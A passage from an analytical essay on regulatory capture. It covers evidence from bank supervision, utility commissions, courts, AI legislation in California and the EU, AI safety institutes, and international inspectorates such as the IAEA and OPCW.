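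Gujarat's regulator approved the changes in 2012 but did not put them into force until January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programs. Software now assigns the auditors. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change issued national rules that copy only part of the design. They require random assignment but also refer to audits that a company assigns itself, and they leave the method of payment to later guidelines. If a government official's report conflicts with the auditor's, the official's prevails. Mongabay India reports that 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at India's state pollution boards were vacant in March 2025, so in many places there may be few people to act on an auditor's findings.

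### Two supervisors for one bank

In theory, splitting oversight between regulators makes collusion harder. American banking offers a good test of this. Under a 1994 law, federal and state examiners alternate in examining many state-chartered banks, with an examination every 12 or 18 months. The law fixes the schedule, so a bank in trouble cannot choose the easier examiner. Both examiners rate banks on the same scale, from 1 (sound) to 5 (in severe difficulty).

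Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, compared the ratings that the same banks received from each side between 1996 and 2010.

| Supervisor | Share of all downgrades | Share of downgrades to 3 or worse | Share of upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal | 62% | 69% | 45% |
| State | 38% | 31% | 55% |

Federal examiners were clearly tougher than state examiners, who partly reversed the federal decisions. The gap was widest in judging the quality of a bank's management, where examiners have the most room for judgment. Under federal supervision, banks reported more bad loans and held more capital, but did not slow their lending. Some began adjusting their accounts in the six months before a federal visit.

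The leniency seems to have done harm, although a tougher examiner is not necessarily a better one. The federal–state gap was larger in states where more banks failed. Banks that federal examiners had treated unusually harshly compared with state examiners were also more likely to get into severe trouble later, by about 40 percent for each standard deviation in the gap. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove leniency caused the trouble. The published version of *Inconsistent Regulators* is more cautious than the 2013 draft, saying only that inconsistency "may" make regulation less effective.

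State examiners were most lenient where local unemployment was high and where their agencies were short of staff and money. The 2013 draft found no support for corruption or the revolving door as an explanation. That conclusion is not entirely secure, because an earlier draft by Agarwal and colleagues said that capture by industry could explain some of the differences between states. State regulators disputed some of the data. They also objected, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, that two of the four researchers worked for the Federal Reserve system, one of the federal supervisors in the comparison.

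A state official who spares a struggling bank to protect local jobs may be serving voters, if shortsightedly. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, this would be capture only if the banks had brought it about. The finding on staff and budgets is still one of the few pieces of statistical evidence that a regulator's own resources make it stricter. The rest of the case for in-house expertise comes mostly from selected examples, such as Cuéllar's health agencies, or from models such as McCarty's.

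Having two supervisors helps only if the stricter one can prevail. Before the 1994 law, federal and state supervisors usually both examined a bank every year. When they began to alternate, banks' ratings improved and their capital fell slightly compared with similar banks whose supervision had not changed. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that alternating was more lenient than examining together. Supervision can be worse still if firms may choose their regulator. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision after its previous regulators had questioned its property appraisals and some of its riskier loans.

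### Elected regulators and consumer advocates

Voters could in principle check regulators where other regulators fail to. About ten American states elect the commissioners who set electricity prices, while in most others the governor appoints them. The economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate argued in 2003 that elections should favor consumers. Few people choose a governor because of electricity prices, so a governor can appoint someone friendly to the industry without losing many votes, but prices are one of the main issues in an election for utility commissioner. They found that households paid less for electricity in states with elected commissioners.

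This is weaker evidence than the bank study, because states choose their own systems and may differ in other ways. Low prices can also hurt consumers later if utilities put off investment. Other researchers found that utilities had lower credit ratings in states with elected commissioners, which suggests that lenders saw this risk. Elections also let an industry spend money to influence who regulates it. The parent company of Arizona's largest electric utility admitted in 2019 that it had secretly spent $10.7 million to influence elections in 2014, including the one for the commission that regulates the utility. But voters do sometimes pay attention. In November 2025, after steep rises in electricity bills, Georgians voted out two of their five commissioners.

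Job security may matter as much as the method of selection. The economist Clare Leaver found in 2009 that commissioners with shorter terms started fewer price reviews when utilities' costs were falling, and that households in their states paid more. She argued that officials worried about keeping their jobs avoid angering a company that could publicize their mistakes, which would give the company influence without a bribe or a job offer.

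Some states instead fund an advocate to argue for consumers before the regulator. Daniel Schwarcz studied such programs in insurance for Carpenter and Moss's volume. According to Moss and Carpenter's summary, the programs work best when the advocates share a clear purpose and have expertise and public legitimacy. This conclusion comes from comparing programs, not from an experiment. In electricity, Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller reported in 2014 that regulators allowed utilities lower returns in states with a consumer advocate. As with elections, the advocate may not be the cause, because a state that creates one may already be less friendly to its utilities.

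An advocate also needs funding. If the legislature provides it, an industry can lobby to cut it. If donors provide it, the evidence on nonprofits that echo their corporate funders suggests that regulators should ask who the donors are.

### Press coverage

Newspapers can make a scattered public care about an issue long enough to defeat an organized industry. Alexander Dyck, David Moss and Luigi Zingales tested this with votes in Congress in the early twentieth century, when popular magazines ran long exposés of corporate abuses. Legislators were more likely to depart from their usual voting pattern after an exposé on the subject of the vote. The study is better evidence than a single success story because it compares how the same politicians voted on different occasions. But editors may have chosen subjects that already angered the public, and the votes concerned new laws, not how agencies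 enforced existing ones.

Moss and Mary Oey studied three cases in which weakly organized groups had beaten stronger ones. In each case, Congress acted after alarming press coverage. For example, it created the Superfund program in 1980, over the chemical industry's fierce objections, after national coverage of Love Canal, a neighborhood in New York State built on and around a chemical dump. Like the studies of the FDA's victories, their study includes no failures for comparison.

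Attention also fades. Taxes on oil and chemical companies paid for much of the Superfund cleanup until they expired at the end of 1995, and Congress did not renew the chemical tax until 2021. Press coverage helps even less when the harm is hidden or the facts are secret. Journalists could interview families at Love Canal, but they could not have inspected Boeing's software before the crashes, and they would have similar trouble with a classified report on an AI laboratory.

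### Comment periods, courts and White House review

Three more of the standard American safeguards regulate how agencies make decisions. Political scientists disagree about the purpose of one of them, the notice-and-comment procedure. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued in 1987 that Congress uses such procedures to control agencies. Steven Croley argued in 2008 that they make agencies more independent of Congress, because open files and public comments let weaker groups follow what an agency is doing. Industry lobbyists and congressional staff would find out anyway, so openness helps everyone else more.

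Croley relies on case studies in which agencies adopted rules that powerful industries opposed, including the FDA's 1996 tobacco rule. They show that an agency can use the rulemaking procedure to build public support. But statistically, comments from business have the most success. The procedure probably does more to expose industry influence than to prevent it.

Courts can overturn a captured decision, and federal judges are hard to capture because they serve for life and hear every kind of case. Elizabeth Magill therefore calls for more court review. But *Courts and Regulatory Capture*, Magill's chapter in the 2014 volume, also describes courts as "purely reactive" and notes that they review only a tiny share of what agencies do. Someone with the right to sue has to bring a case, and Komesar and Wagner, in *The Administrative Process from the Bottom Up*, stress that the effect of court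 review depends on who takes part. Industries can usually afford to take part. Courts overturned the tobacco rule and weakened the salmonella standard, so judges helped the industry at two of the agencies that most clearly resisted one. The judges may have been right about the law in both cases, but these rulings make it hard to count court review simply as a protection against capture. Magill's argument for expanding it is also untested.

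The same is true of the case for central review. Since 1981 a White House office, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, has checked whether the benefits of agencies' major rules justify their costs. Livermore and Revesz (2013), in *Can Executive Review Help Prevent Capture?*, argue that the office is hard to capture because it is a generalist. A chemical company deals with the Environmental Protection Agency constantly, so it can benefit from a friendship there again and again, whereas the White House office only occasionally reviews rules that affect the company. The office also consults other agencies, and its heads have usually had few ties to any one industry.

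In The Regulatory Review's *The Anti-Capture Justification for Regulatory Review*, Livermore and Revesz call this case "compelling in theory". They say its main weakness is that the office reviews agencies' actions but not their failures to act, so it has nothing to review if an industry persuades an agency to drop a rule. They propose that the office also examine rejected or ignored petitions for new rules.

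The limited evidence does not favor their theory. Haeder and Yackee found that rules were more likely to change during the review when only business groups had lobbied. A generalist also knows less about each industry, so it may have to rely more on what others tell it. In September 2011 the White House blocked a stricter limit on ozone after one such review (Bubb and Warren, 2012). The decision shows that the review can remove a public protection as well as a favor to industry. It does not prove capture, since President Obama may have honestly judged the costs too high in a weak economy. Steinzor (2012) wants the president to end the review of individual rules altogether.

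The 2014 volume contains other untested ideas. James Kwak suggests appointing official "devil's advocates" inside agencies to challenge the prevailing view, and hiring staff from more varied backgrounds. McCarty's proposal for separate training and careers in complex fields is also untested, since he infers it from a model. These ideas are all plausible, and an agency could test most of them cheaply, for example by assigning a devil's advocate to a random half of its major rules.

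### When closeness helps

Most of these safeguards are meant to keep regulators and industry apart. Reiss argues that this can be a mistake, because firms have information that nobody else has and are more willing to share it with a friendly regulator. Firms can also warn about side effects that an agency has overlooked, and it costs less to enforce rules that they follow willingly.

Reiss's best example is the FAA's program for reporting safety problems without punishment. Between 1990 and 2009 the agency signed agreements with 73 airlines, and a 2001 regulation also promised to keep the reports from the public. The immunity does not cover crimes, or problems that an airline reports only because an inspection is coming. Russell Mills, who studied the program closely, found that the reports led to new mandatory safety orders. Fatal accidents have become much rarer since the 1960s, though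 Reiss does not claim the program was the cause. Reiss describes the article as a thought piece without new data.

Part of the disagreement is about the definition of capture. A program that makes flying safer does not shift policy away from the public interest, so Carpenter and Moss would not call it capture. Reiss replies that one can often tell collaboration from capture only from the results, which come too late to help an official decide how friendly to be.

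The firm's own interests may be a better guide. An airline loses customers and aircraft in a crash, so it has its own reasons to want dangerous faults fixed. A factory in Gujarat loses almost nothing when its neighbors breathe dirty air, and comfortable relationships between factories and auditors there produced false data. Closeness should therefore be safest where the firm would bear much of the harm itself. An AI developer could fit either case, since it would suffer from some accidents but might profit from secretly breaking a ban.

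In a 1991 article, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed *tripartism* as a way to keep the benefits of cooperation between regulators and firms while limiting the risk of capture. A public interest group joins the regulator and the firm as a third party. It sees all the information the regulator sees, has a seat at the negotiations and can take the firm to court if the regulator will not. A firm then gains little by winning over the regulator alone. Other groups can compete for the role, which is meant to prevent the firm from winning over the group as well.

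The proposal rests on a model and general reasoning, and it conflicts with the FAA's program over confidentiality. Airlines report their mistakes partly because the FAA keeps the reports confidential, and they might stop if an outside group could read the reports and sue. A regulator may have to choose between learning more and letting others check how it uses the information.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

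Almost all of these safeguards depend on institutions outside the agency. Congress has to fund the experts and advocates, courts have to enforce the procedures, and journalists need information from officials or documents. The safeguards therefore last only as long as those institutions are willing to maintain them. Recent events in the United States have tested one of the oldest safeguards.

Since the late nineteenth century, Congress has given many regulatory powers to commissions whose members serve fixed terms. Laws typically let the president dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld this protection for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without giving a cause, as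 the ABA Journal reports. He has dismissed dozens of members of such commissions, including Democrats at the agencies for workplace discrimination and product safety.

Lower courts ordered Slaughter's reinstatement because the 1935 precedent still stood. The Supreme Court put the order on hold in September 2025 and ruled 6–3 against Slaughter on June 29, 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone. An agency uses that power when it makes binding rules, judges cases or sues companies, so the majority concluded that the president must be able to dismiss the people who run it. The ruling formally covers only the FTC, but the president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions at will.

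On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, upholding the protection for its governors because of what it called a "distinct historical tradition". *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes this as a narrow decision, which found that the administration had not let Governor Lisa Cook answer the accusations against her. The three dissenting justices in *Slaughter* asked why only the agency that sets monetary policy should be exempt.

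The ruling's effect on capture is less clear. Independence did not stop the railroads from capturing the ICC, and Huntington wanted to end the agency's independence for that reason. Presidents later chose reformers who helped open trucking and the airlines to competition. Chief Justice John Roberts defended the ruling on democratic grounds. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* quotes his argument that officials remain "accountable to the President, and the President to the people" only if the president can remove them.

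But an industry that has the president's support no longer needs to persuade a majority of commissioners, some of whom the previous president may have appointed. Leaver's results for utility commissioners also suggest that insecure officials avoid making powerful enemies. Presidents can now make enforcement stricter or laxer more quickly, so it will probably vary more from one president to the next, as Gordon and Hafer found for coal mines.

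The case is clearer evidence about durability. The protection had survived for ninety years, under presidents of both parties, and it disappeared within sixteen months of Slaughter's dismissal. It failed in practice well before the final ruling, because Slaughter could not do the job while the Supreme Court considered the case. Courts, which are supposed to correct captured agencies, removed this safeguard.

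Over the same few months, Trump removed or weakened several other safeguards against capture. In January 2025 he fired about 17 inspectors general, including the Interior Department's, whose office had exposed the gifts at Lake Charles. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. In February he ordered independent commissions to submit their major rules to the White House for review. In April he told agencies to repeal rules they considered unlawful, and to do so without public comment wherever the law allowed an exception. None of these actions shows that an industry captured an agency.

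Congress still has some options. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies. Congress could, for example, require a commission to have a minimum number of members present, or a supermajority in favor, before it acts. Such rules would make it harder for a president to use a commission, but also harder for the commission to act at all, which would suit firms that want weak enforcement. Congress could also take back some of the commissions' powers. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, noted that a president would probably veto such a law, so it might need a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

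## Evidence from the first years of AI regulation

European and American rules for the most advanced AI are far too new to show whether a regulator has been captured. The European Union's duties for developers of general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks) began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until a year later. California's main law on advanced AI took effect in January 2026. According to Huntington, the Interstate Commerce Commission turned to the railroads for support only after the First World War, about three decades after Congress created it. So far, researchers have mostly studied how companies try to influence the rules.

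### Interviews with policy experts

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is an early study based on 17 interviews from January and February 2024. The interviewees worked on AI policy in government, universities, think tanks and similar bodies, mostly in the United States, and none worked for a company that developed general-purpose AI. The researchers showed them a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which ones mattered most at the time.

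| Channel | Interviews | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose an "AI arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with policymakers |
| Influence on academic research | 10 | Funding laboratories that also need companies' computing power |
| Control of information | 9 | Publishing less about the model GPT-4 than about earlier models |
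| Status | 7 | Politicians wanting to be close to a famous chief executive |
| Influence on the media | 7 | Sponsored articles and events |

These figures count how many experts named each channel, so they are weak evidence of how well it works. They are also consistent with an early stage of regulation, when there were few rules to enforce and companies were still arguing over what the problem was. One interviewee said that companies like to fight in the "technical weeds" because they know the technical details better than anyone else.

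Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was already captured. They mainly feared that companies would secure weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One of the three thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars.

Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, funding research independently of the industry, and enforcing stricter ethics rules for officials who take industry jobs. They also want outside groups to have more access to policymaking. One interviewee stressed the need for access before a draft exists, when powerful companies are most involved. These proposals have not been tested for AI, and most safeguards against capture have not been tested in other fields either. Most interviewees doubted that disclosure rules would be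 enough, and many thought little could be done about cultural capture.

### Who brings evidence to regulators

If companies overwhelm agencies with technical material, their comments on proposed rules should contain more of it than other people's. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested this on 40 federal consultations about AI, including requests for information as well as draft rules. They collected 13,698 comments and removed duplicates and anything shorter than two pages, which left 2,664. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. About four-fifths of the citations it extracted were correct when checked against comments the researchers had labeled themselves.

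The table shows how many sources their model predicts for a comment of typical length, and how often each group cited research and legal sources compared with how often businesses did.

| Commenter | Sources cited | Research, relative to business | Legal sources, relative to business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 4.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Trade association or coalition | 6.7 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Government body | 8.6 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
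| Civil society group | 9.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| University | 9.6 | 8.2 | 1.2 |
| Individual | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Businesses cited less than any other kind of organization, and mostly cited websites. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone let companies capture regulators through superior information. They had expected businesses to cite their own work more than other organizations did, but found no reliable difference. Of the self-citations, 55 percent came from 38 organizations, including 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses and 9 universities.

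A citation count is a poor measure of knowledge, however. A developer describing how its own system behaves may have no outside source to cite, yet may be providing exactly the information an agency lacks. Companies can also leave the legal work to their trade associations, which cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. In the study of financial rules after the 2008 crisis, legal citations were associated with success. Nobody can yet say whether this is true for AI, because many of the consultations have not led to a rule. Tran and colleagues could therefore measure what commenters submitted, but not whether it influenced the outcome.

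### California's two bills

Comparing a law's drafts with its final text comes closer to measuring results. In February 2024, state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and be able to shut a model down. It would also have created a state office to oversee them.

In July the AI developer Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators changed it. Anthropic wanted them to drop the new office and to stop the state from suing over poor safety practices before any harm had occurred. The August amendments removed the office and limited such lawsuits, mostly to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat. They also replaced criminal penalties for false safety statements with civil ones. Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it, but the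 legislature passed it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost and ignored how risky their uses were. Industry had lobbied hard for a veto, but so had some academics and Democratic members of Congress, and a disinterested person could share the governor's stated objection. Newsom asked a group of experts for an alternative. One of the group's leaders, Cuéllar, had studied how health agencies resist industry. The group's report recommended more transparency, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents.

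Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed much of that advice, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office. The law protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53. OpenAI had asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements in place of its own rules, and got a limited version of this for incident reports. Legislators also dropped independent audits, which the bill would have required from 2030. The leading companies already published safety frameworks, so the law mostly required them to continue a voluntary practice. In early 2024, one of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed had predicted that large companies might want the law to codify their existing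 practices. But SB 53 also turned voluntary promises into legal duties, which companies that opposed any state regulation had wanted to avoid.

### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act sets broad duties for general-purpose models, and a code of practice explains how developers can meet them. Independent experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final code appeared in July 2025. About a thousand people and organizations took part, but the developers also had their own workshops with the drafters.

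The clearest change was to the list of risks that developers of the most powerful models must assess. The second draft included large-scale illegal discrimination, but the third moved it to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider. The final code requires companies to assess four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies must consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks, but may decide that there are none to assess. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) argues that the drafters weakened the code at each stage until protections for human rights became optional.

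The change suited the industry, but there is an innocent explanation. The AI Act ties these duties to risks specific to the most capable models, and much weaker systems can also discriminate. Without records of why the drafters changed the list, we cannot tell whether the cause was capture or a cautious reading of the law.

Companies also lost some arguments. The final code still calls for outside evaluators to test the riskiest models, although a company can avoid this if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looks for qualified evaluators and finds none. Meta refused to sign, saying the code went beyond the Act. Most other leading American developers signed, though Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. The Commission refused,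 and the duties for general-purpose models began on time.

The industry did better after the Act was passed. A company that loses over the text of a law can still gain a good deal from delay. Birhane and colleagues criticize the Commission for taking up the industry's call to "simplify" the Act before it was fully in force. An amendment then postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 or later, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026.

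### Two opposite accusations

Critics accuse AI companies of wanting too much regulation and of wanting too little. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The claim that leading companies promote safety rules to shut out rivals was common again in the American debate of September 2026. The academic version, in *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026), is that lawmakers who know little about AI turn to the companies that do, and those companies recommend standards that match their own practices, knowing that smaller competitors will struggle to comply. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* likewise says that established AI companies often write regulation.

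Some evidence supports this. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Licensing is a classic barrier to entry, although Altman also said that the rules should not slow down smaller companies. Anthropic has lobbied for safety laws and in 2026 gave $20 million to a political group that favors them. These actions show that the companies sought some regulation, but not that they did so to exclude competitors, because a company that sincerely feared its own technology would have done the same.

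The accusation fails more clearly on the second part of Carpenter and Moss's test, which requires an actual shift in policy. Congress never created a licensing agency. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it burdens the leaders and mostly spares new companies. Larger companies still have some advantage under this threshold. If compliance cost a hypothetical $5 million a year, it would consume 1 percent of revenue for a company at the threshold but only 0.05 percent for one with $10 billion in revenue. That difference is real but small compared with the cost of training a leading model.

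Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some complaints about capture, because they came from companies and investors who would themselves gain from looser rules. People who want no regulatory barriers at all can use the argument that incumbents shape rules to keep competitors out.

There is much more evidence for the opposite accusation, that the industry works to weaken regulation. Experts told Wei and colleagues about attempts to narrow the EU's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising the computing-power threshold for its stricter rules. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, lobbied for looser rules after co-founding the AI company Mistral. Investors and executives, including the firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, have pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly policies. Wei and colleagues also report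 that many companies that support regulation in public support it much less in private.

Birhane and colleagues tried to count such tactics. They listed 27 "capture mechanisms" and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. Their results depend heavily on which articles they read. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection, but in only 3 percent of the 75 Reuters articles found through a systematic search. The two readers of each article initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100, and settled the rest by discussion. The list also includes breaking existing laws, such as copyright law, though a company that breaks a law hasn't necessarily captured a regulator. The study is a useful catalog of tactics, but Birhane and colleagues say that it does not measure the extent of capture.

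The industry's efforts have sometimes failed badly. Large technology companies supported a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025, President Trump gave supporters of a ban part of what they wanted by ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

There is good evidence of intent and action for corrosive capture. Policy has also moved in the industry's direction in several cases, and the SB 1047 amendments can be matched to a company's written requests. The first part of the test, the public interest, is harder to settle. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation, from preventing harm to competitiveness, and a change that serves one may damage another. Someone who thought SB 1047 would have held back useful research could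 see the amendments as corrections. The accusation that companies weakened regulation comes closer to meeting the test than the accusation that they used it to shut out rivals, but neither has met it yet.

Anthropic got legislators to weaken SB 1047 and then supported SB 53. These actions are compatible, and they suggest that the company wanted moderate rules it could accept. Knowing its motives doesn't settle whether those rules are too weak for the public, which is a question about AI safety.

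### Why AI may be prone to capture

Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues that the field has enormous potential for capture. Dickinson cites three reasons from Metcalf's article: the technology changes quickly, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. These conditions make one another worse. After a regulator catches up with one generation of models, it soon has to ask the companies about the next, and the few companies it can ask are rich enough to hire its experts.

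These are reasons to expect capture, and Metcalf warns about what could happen. Drug regulation shares at least two of these features, since companies know far more than the regulator at first and large firms dominate the market. Yet drug companies must hand over their trial results to the FDA, and they feared it for decades. Concentration is also only a partial explanation, because a few rich companies may disagree, as Anthropic and its competitors did over SB 1047. Other industries could add to the pressure on regulators. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, points out that AI threatens established groups such as lawyers and media companies.

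The government bodies that test advanced models still depend on the industry. Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes them as technical bodies with no regulatory powers. The British institute had about £100 million to spend until 2030, while the American one had $10 million for 2024–2025 and around a dozen staff. Without legal powers, an institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. In April 2024 Politico reported that several leading companies had not yet given the British institute access to unreleased models, although they had promised the previous autumn to cooperate.

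The institutes depend on the industry for expertise too. Several of the British institute's senior scientists came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. In *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, the AI Now Institute complains that companies such as Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, helped set many of the standards that the two institutes used to assess models. Araujo and colleagues call the close relationship with industry productive but say it might affect the institutes' impartiality.

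So far there is little sign that it has kept the British institute quiet. The institute has reported finding ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, which no developer would have wanted made public. But a company that disliked such findings could withhold its next model, and the institute could not compel it to provide access.

The EU has gone further. Since August 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand documents and access to a model, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office therefore does not need a company's permission, but it still needs people who can understand what it obtains. A world enforcer would need both the powers and the people from the start, because a developer hiding a banned system would not volunteer it for testing.

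## The record of international inspectors, courts and lenders

International bodies already inspect nuclear sites, judge disputes between governments and set the terms of emergency loans. They are the closest equivalents of a world enforcer, although none of them can force a powerful state to do anything. Member states are more likely than companies to capture such a body, because they fund it, choose its head and are among the parties whose conduct it examines.

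Capture is harder to define for an international body. If an oil company gets its way with an American agency, Congress can object that it gave the agency other instructions. But the United States is one of the governments that instruct an international inspectorate, so getting its way there is not necessarily capture. A fair test is whether a state has pulled the body away from the rules its members agreed on, by means those rules don't allow.

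### Nuclear inspectors in Iraq and Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Before 1991 it missed a large secret weapons program in Iraq because its inspectors mostly visited sites that Iraq had declared, not because anyone had captured the agency.

In 2003 the US government argued that Iraq had revived its nuclear program, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) did not agree. Its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, presented *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* to the UN Security Council on March 7. By then inspectors had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites, including 21 they had never visited before. American officials had emphasized Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminum tubes, which they thought were for enriching uranium. The agency's centrifuge experts traced the tubes' specifications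 to measurements Iraq had taken from imported rockets before 1987, and concluded that Iraq was probably trying to copy the rockets. Other governments had supplied documents that seemed to record a uranium deal between Iraq and Niger. The agency compared them with genuine letters from Niger's government and found that the documents were "not authentic".

ElBaradei reported "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear program. American investigators who searched Iraq after the war confirmed this, concluding that the program had ended in 1991. But his report did not stop the United States from invading. UN News' *IAEA should return to Iraq as soon as possible, Security Council told* dates the inspectors' departure to March 17, and the invasion began three days later. The US government then opposed a third term for ElBaradei, but it found little support and gave up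 in 2005. He won the Nobel Peace Prize that autumn.

The agency's position on Iran is more contested. On June 12, 2025, its board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran was breaching its obligations to inspectors. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined nine days later. Iranian officials accused Rafael Grossi, the current director general, of helping to make the attack possible. Yet within a week of the vote, Grossi said publicly that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. He would have had little reason to volunteer this if he had been working for the attackers.

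Since then the agency has been unable to monitor most of what it is supposed to. The Associated Press article *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes a confidential IAEA report from November 2026. Inspectors had not entered the bombed sites since June 2025 and could not verify a stockpile of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short step from weapons grade. They should normally check this material every month. The agency admitted that it "does not know" the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared just before the first strikes.

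The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, and Iran now argues that monitoring can't resume while President Trump threatens further strikes. It also objects to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear program, and says the IAEA must keep what it learns confidential. Grossi told the Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). At the IAEA's November board meeting, four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling", and Grossi said the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

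Iran's fear of attack may be sincere, an excuse, or both. Either way, the agency needs the consent of the country it inspects, and military action by other members has made Iran's consent harder to get. There is little sign that anyone has captured the agency, but it can no longer do the most important part of its job in Iran.

### The removal of José Bustani

ElBaradei kept his post, but José Bustani had lost his in April 2002. Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first director general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects military and industrial sites under a treaty in force since 1997. The member states had renewed his appointment by acclamation in May 2000, for a second term due to end in May 2005.

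*Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger 2002) describes the U.S. effort to remove the head of the OPCW. In early 2002 the United States first asked Brazil to help remove him, then proposed a no-confidence motion to the OPCW's Executive Council. The motion got 17 votes in favor and 5 against, with 18 abstentions, well short of the required two-thirds of members. The United States then called a special session of all member states, which voted on April 22 to dismiss him by 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions. Abstentions did not count, so the 48 votes were 87 percent of those cast, but they came from just under half of the delegations that took part. Many European countries supported the dismissal, while Russia, China, Brazil, Mexico, Iran, Cuba and Belarus opposed it.

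The US government accused Bustani of mismanaging the organization's money, destroying staff morale and threatening five countries with punitive inspections. The OPCW could carry out only 55 percent of the inspections it had planned for that year. Bustani blamed "chronic underfunding" and said that the United States had itself imposed an inadequate budget. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, noted that he had also tried to bring countries such as Iraq into the treaty, and American officials complained that he had offered his inspectors for UN work there. Bustani said that Washington had found him too independent.

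The means are somewhat clearer than the motive. The United States paid 22 percent of the OPCW's budget, and an OPCW official told Brugger that Washington had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest of its dues if Bustani stayed. If so, this was capture by financial threat. A government that thought the charges against Bustani were weak might still have voted to dismiss him to keep the inspectors working.

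Bustani took his case to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which ruled in *Judgment No. 2232* in July 2003 that his dismissal had been unlawful. It did not decide whether the United States had threatened to withhold money. It found that the reasons given were extremely vague and that he had been denied a fair procedure before an impartial body. It also said that officials would be "vulnerable to pressures and to political change" if member states could end a fixed term whenever they liked. The US Supreme Court later took nearly the opposite view of American commissioners in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

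Bustani's win did not undo the harm, because he had not asked for his job back and a successor had been in place for a year. The tribunal awarded him his lost salary, €50,000 in moral damages and €5,000 in costs. The OPCW had to pay, so its members shared the cost, and the United States paid only its usual portion. A state that wants to remove an inspector could easily accept that price.

### How international judges vote

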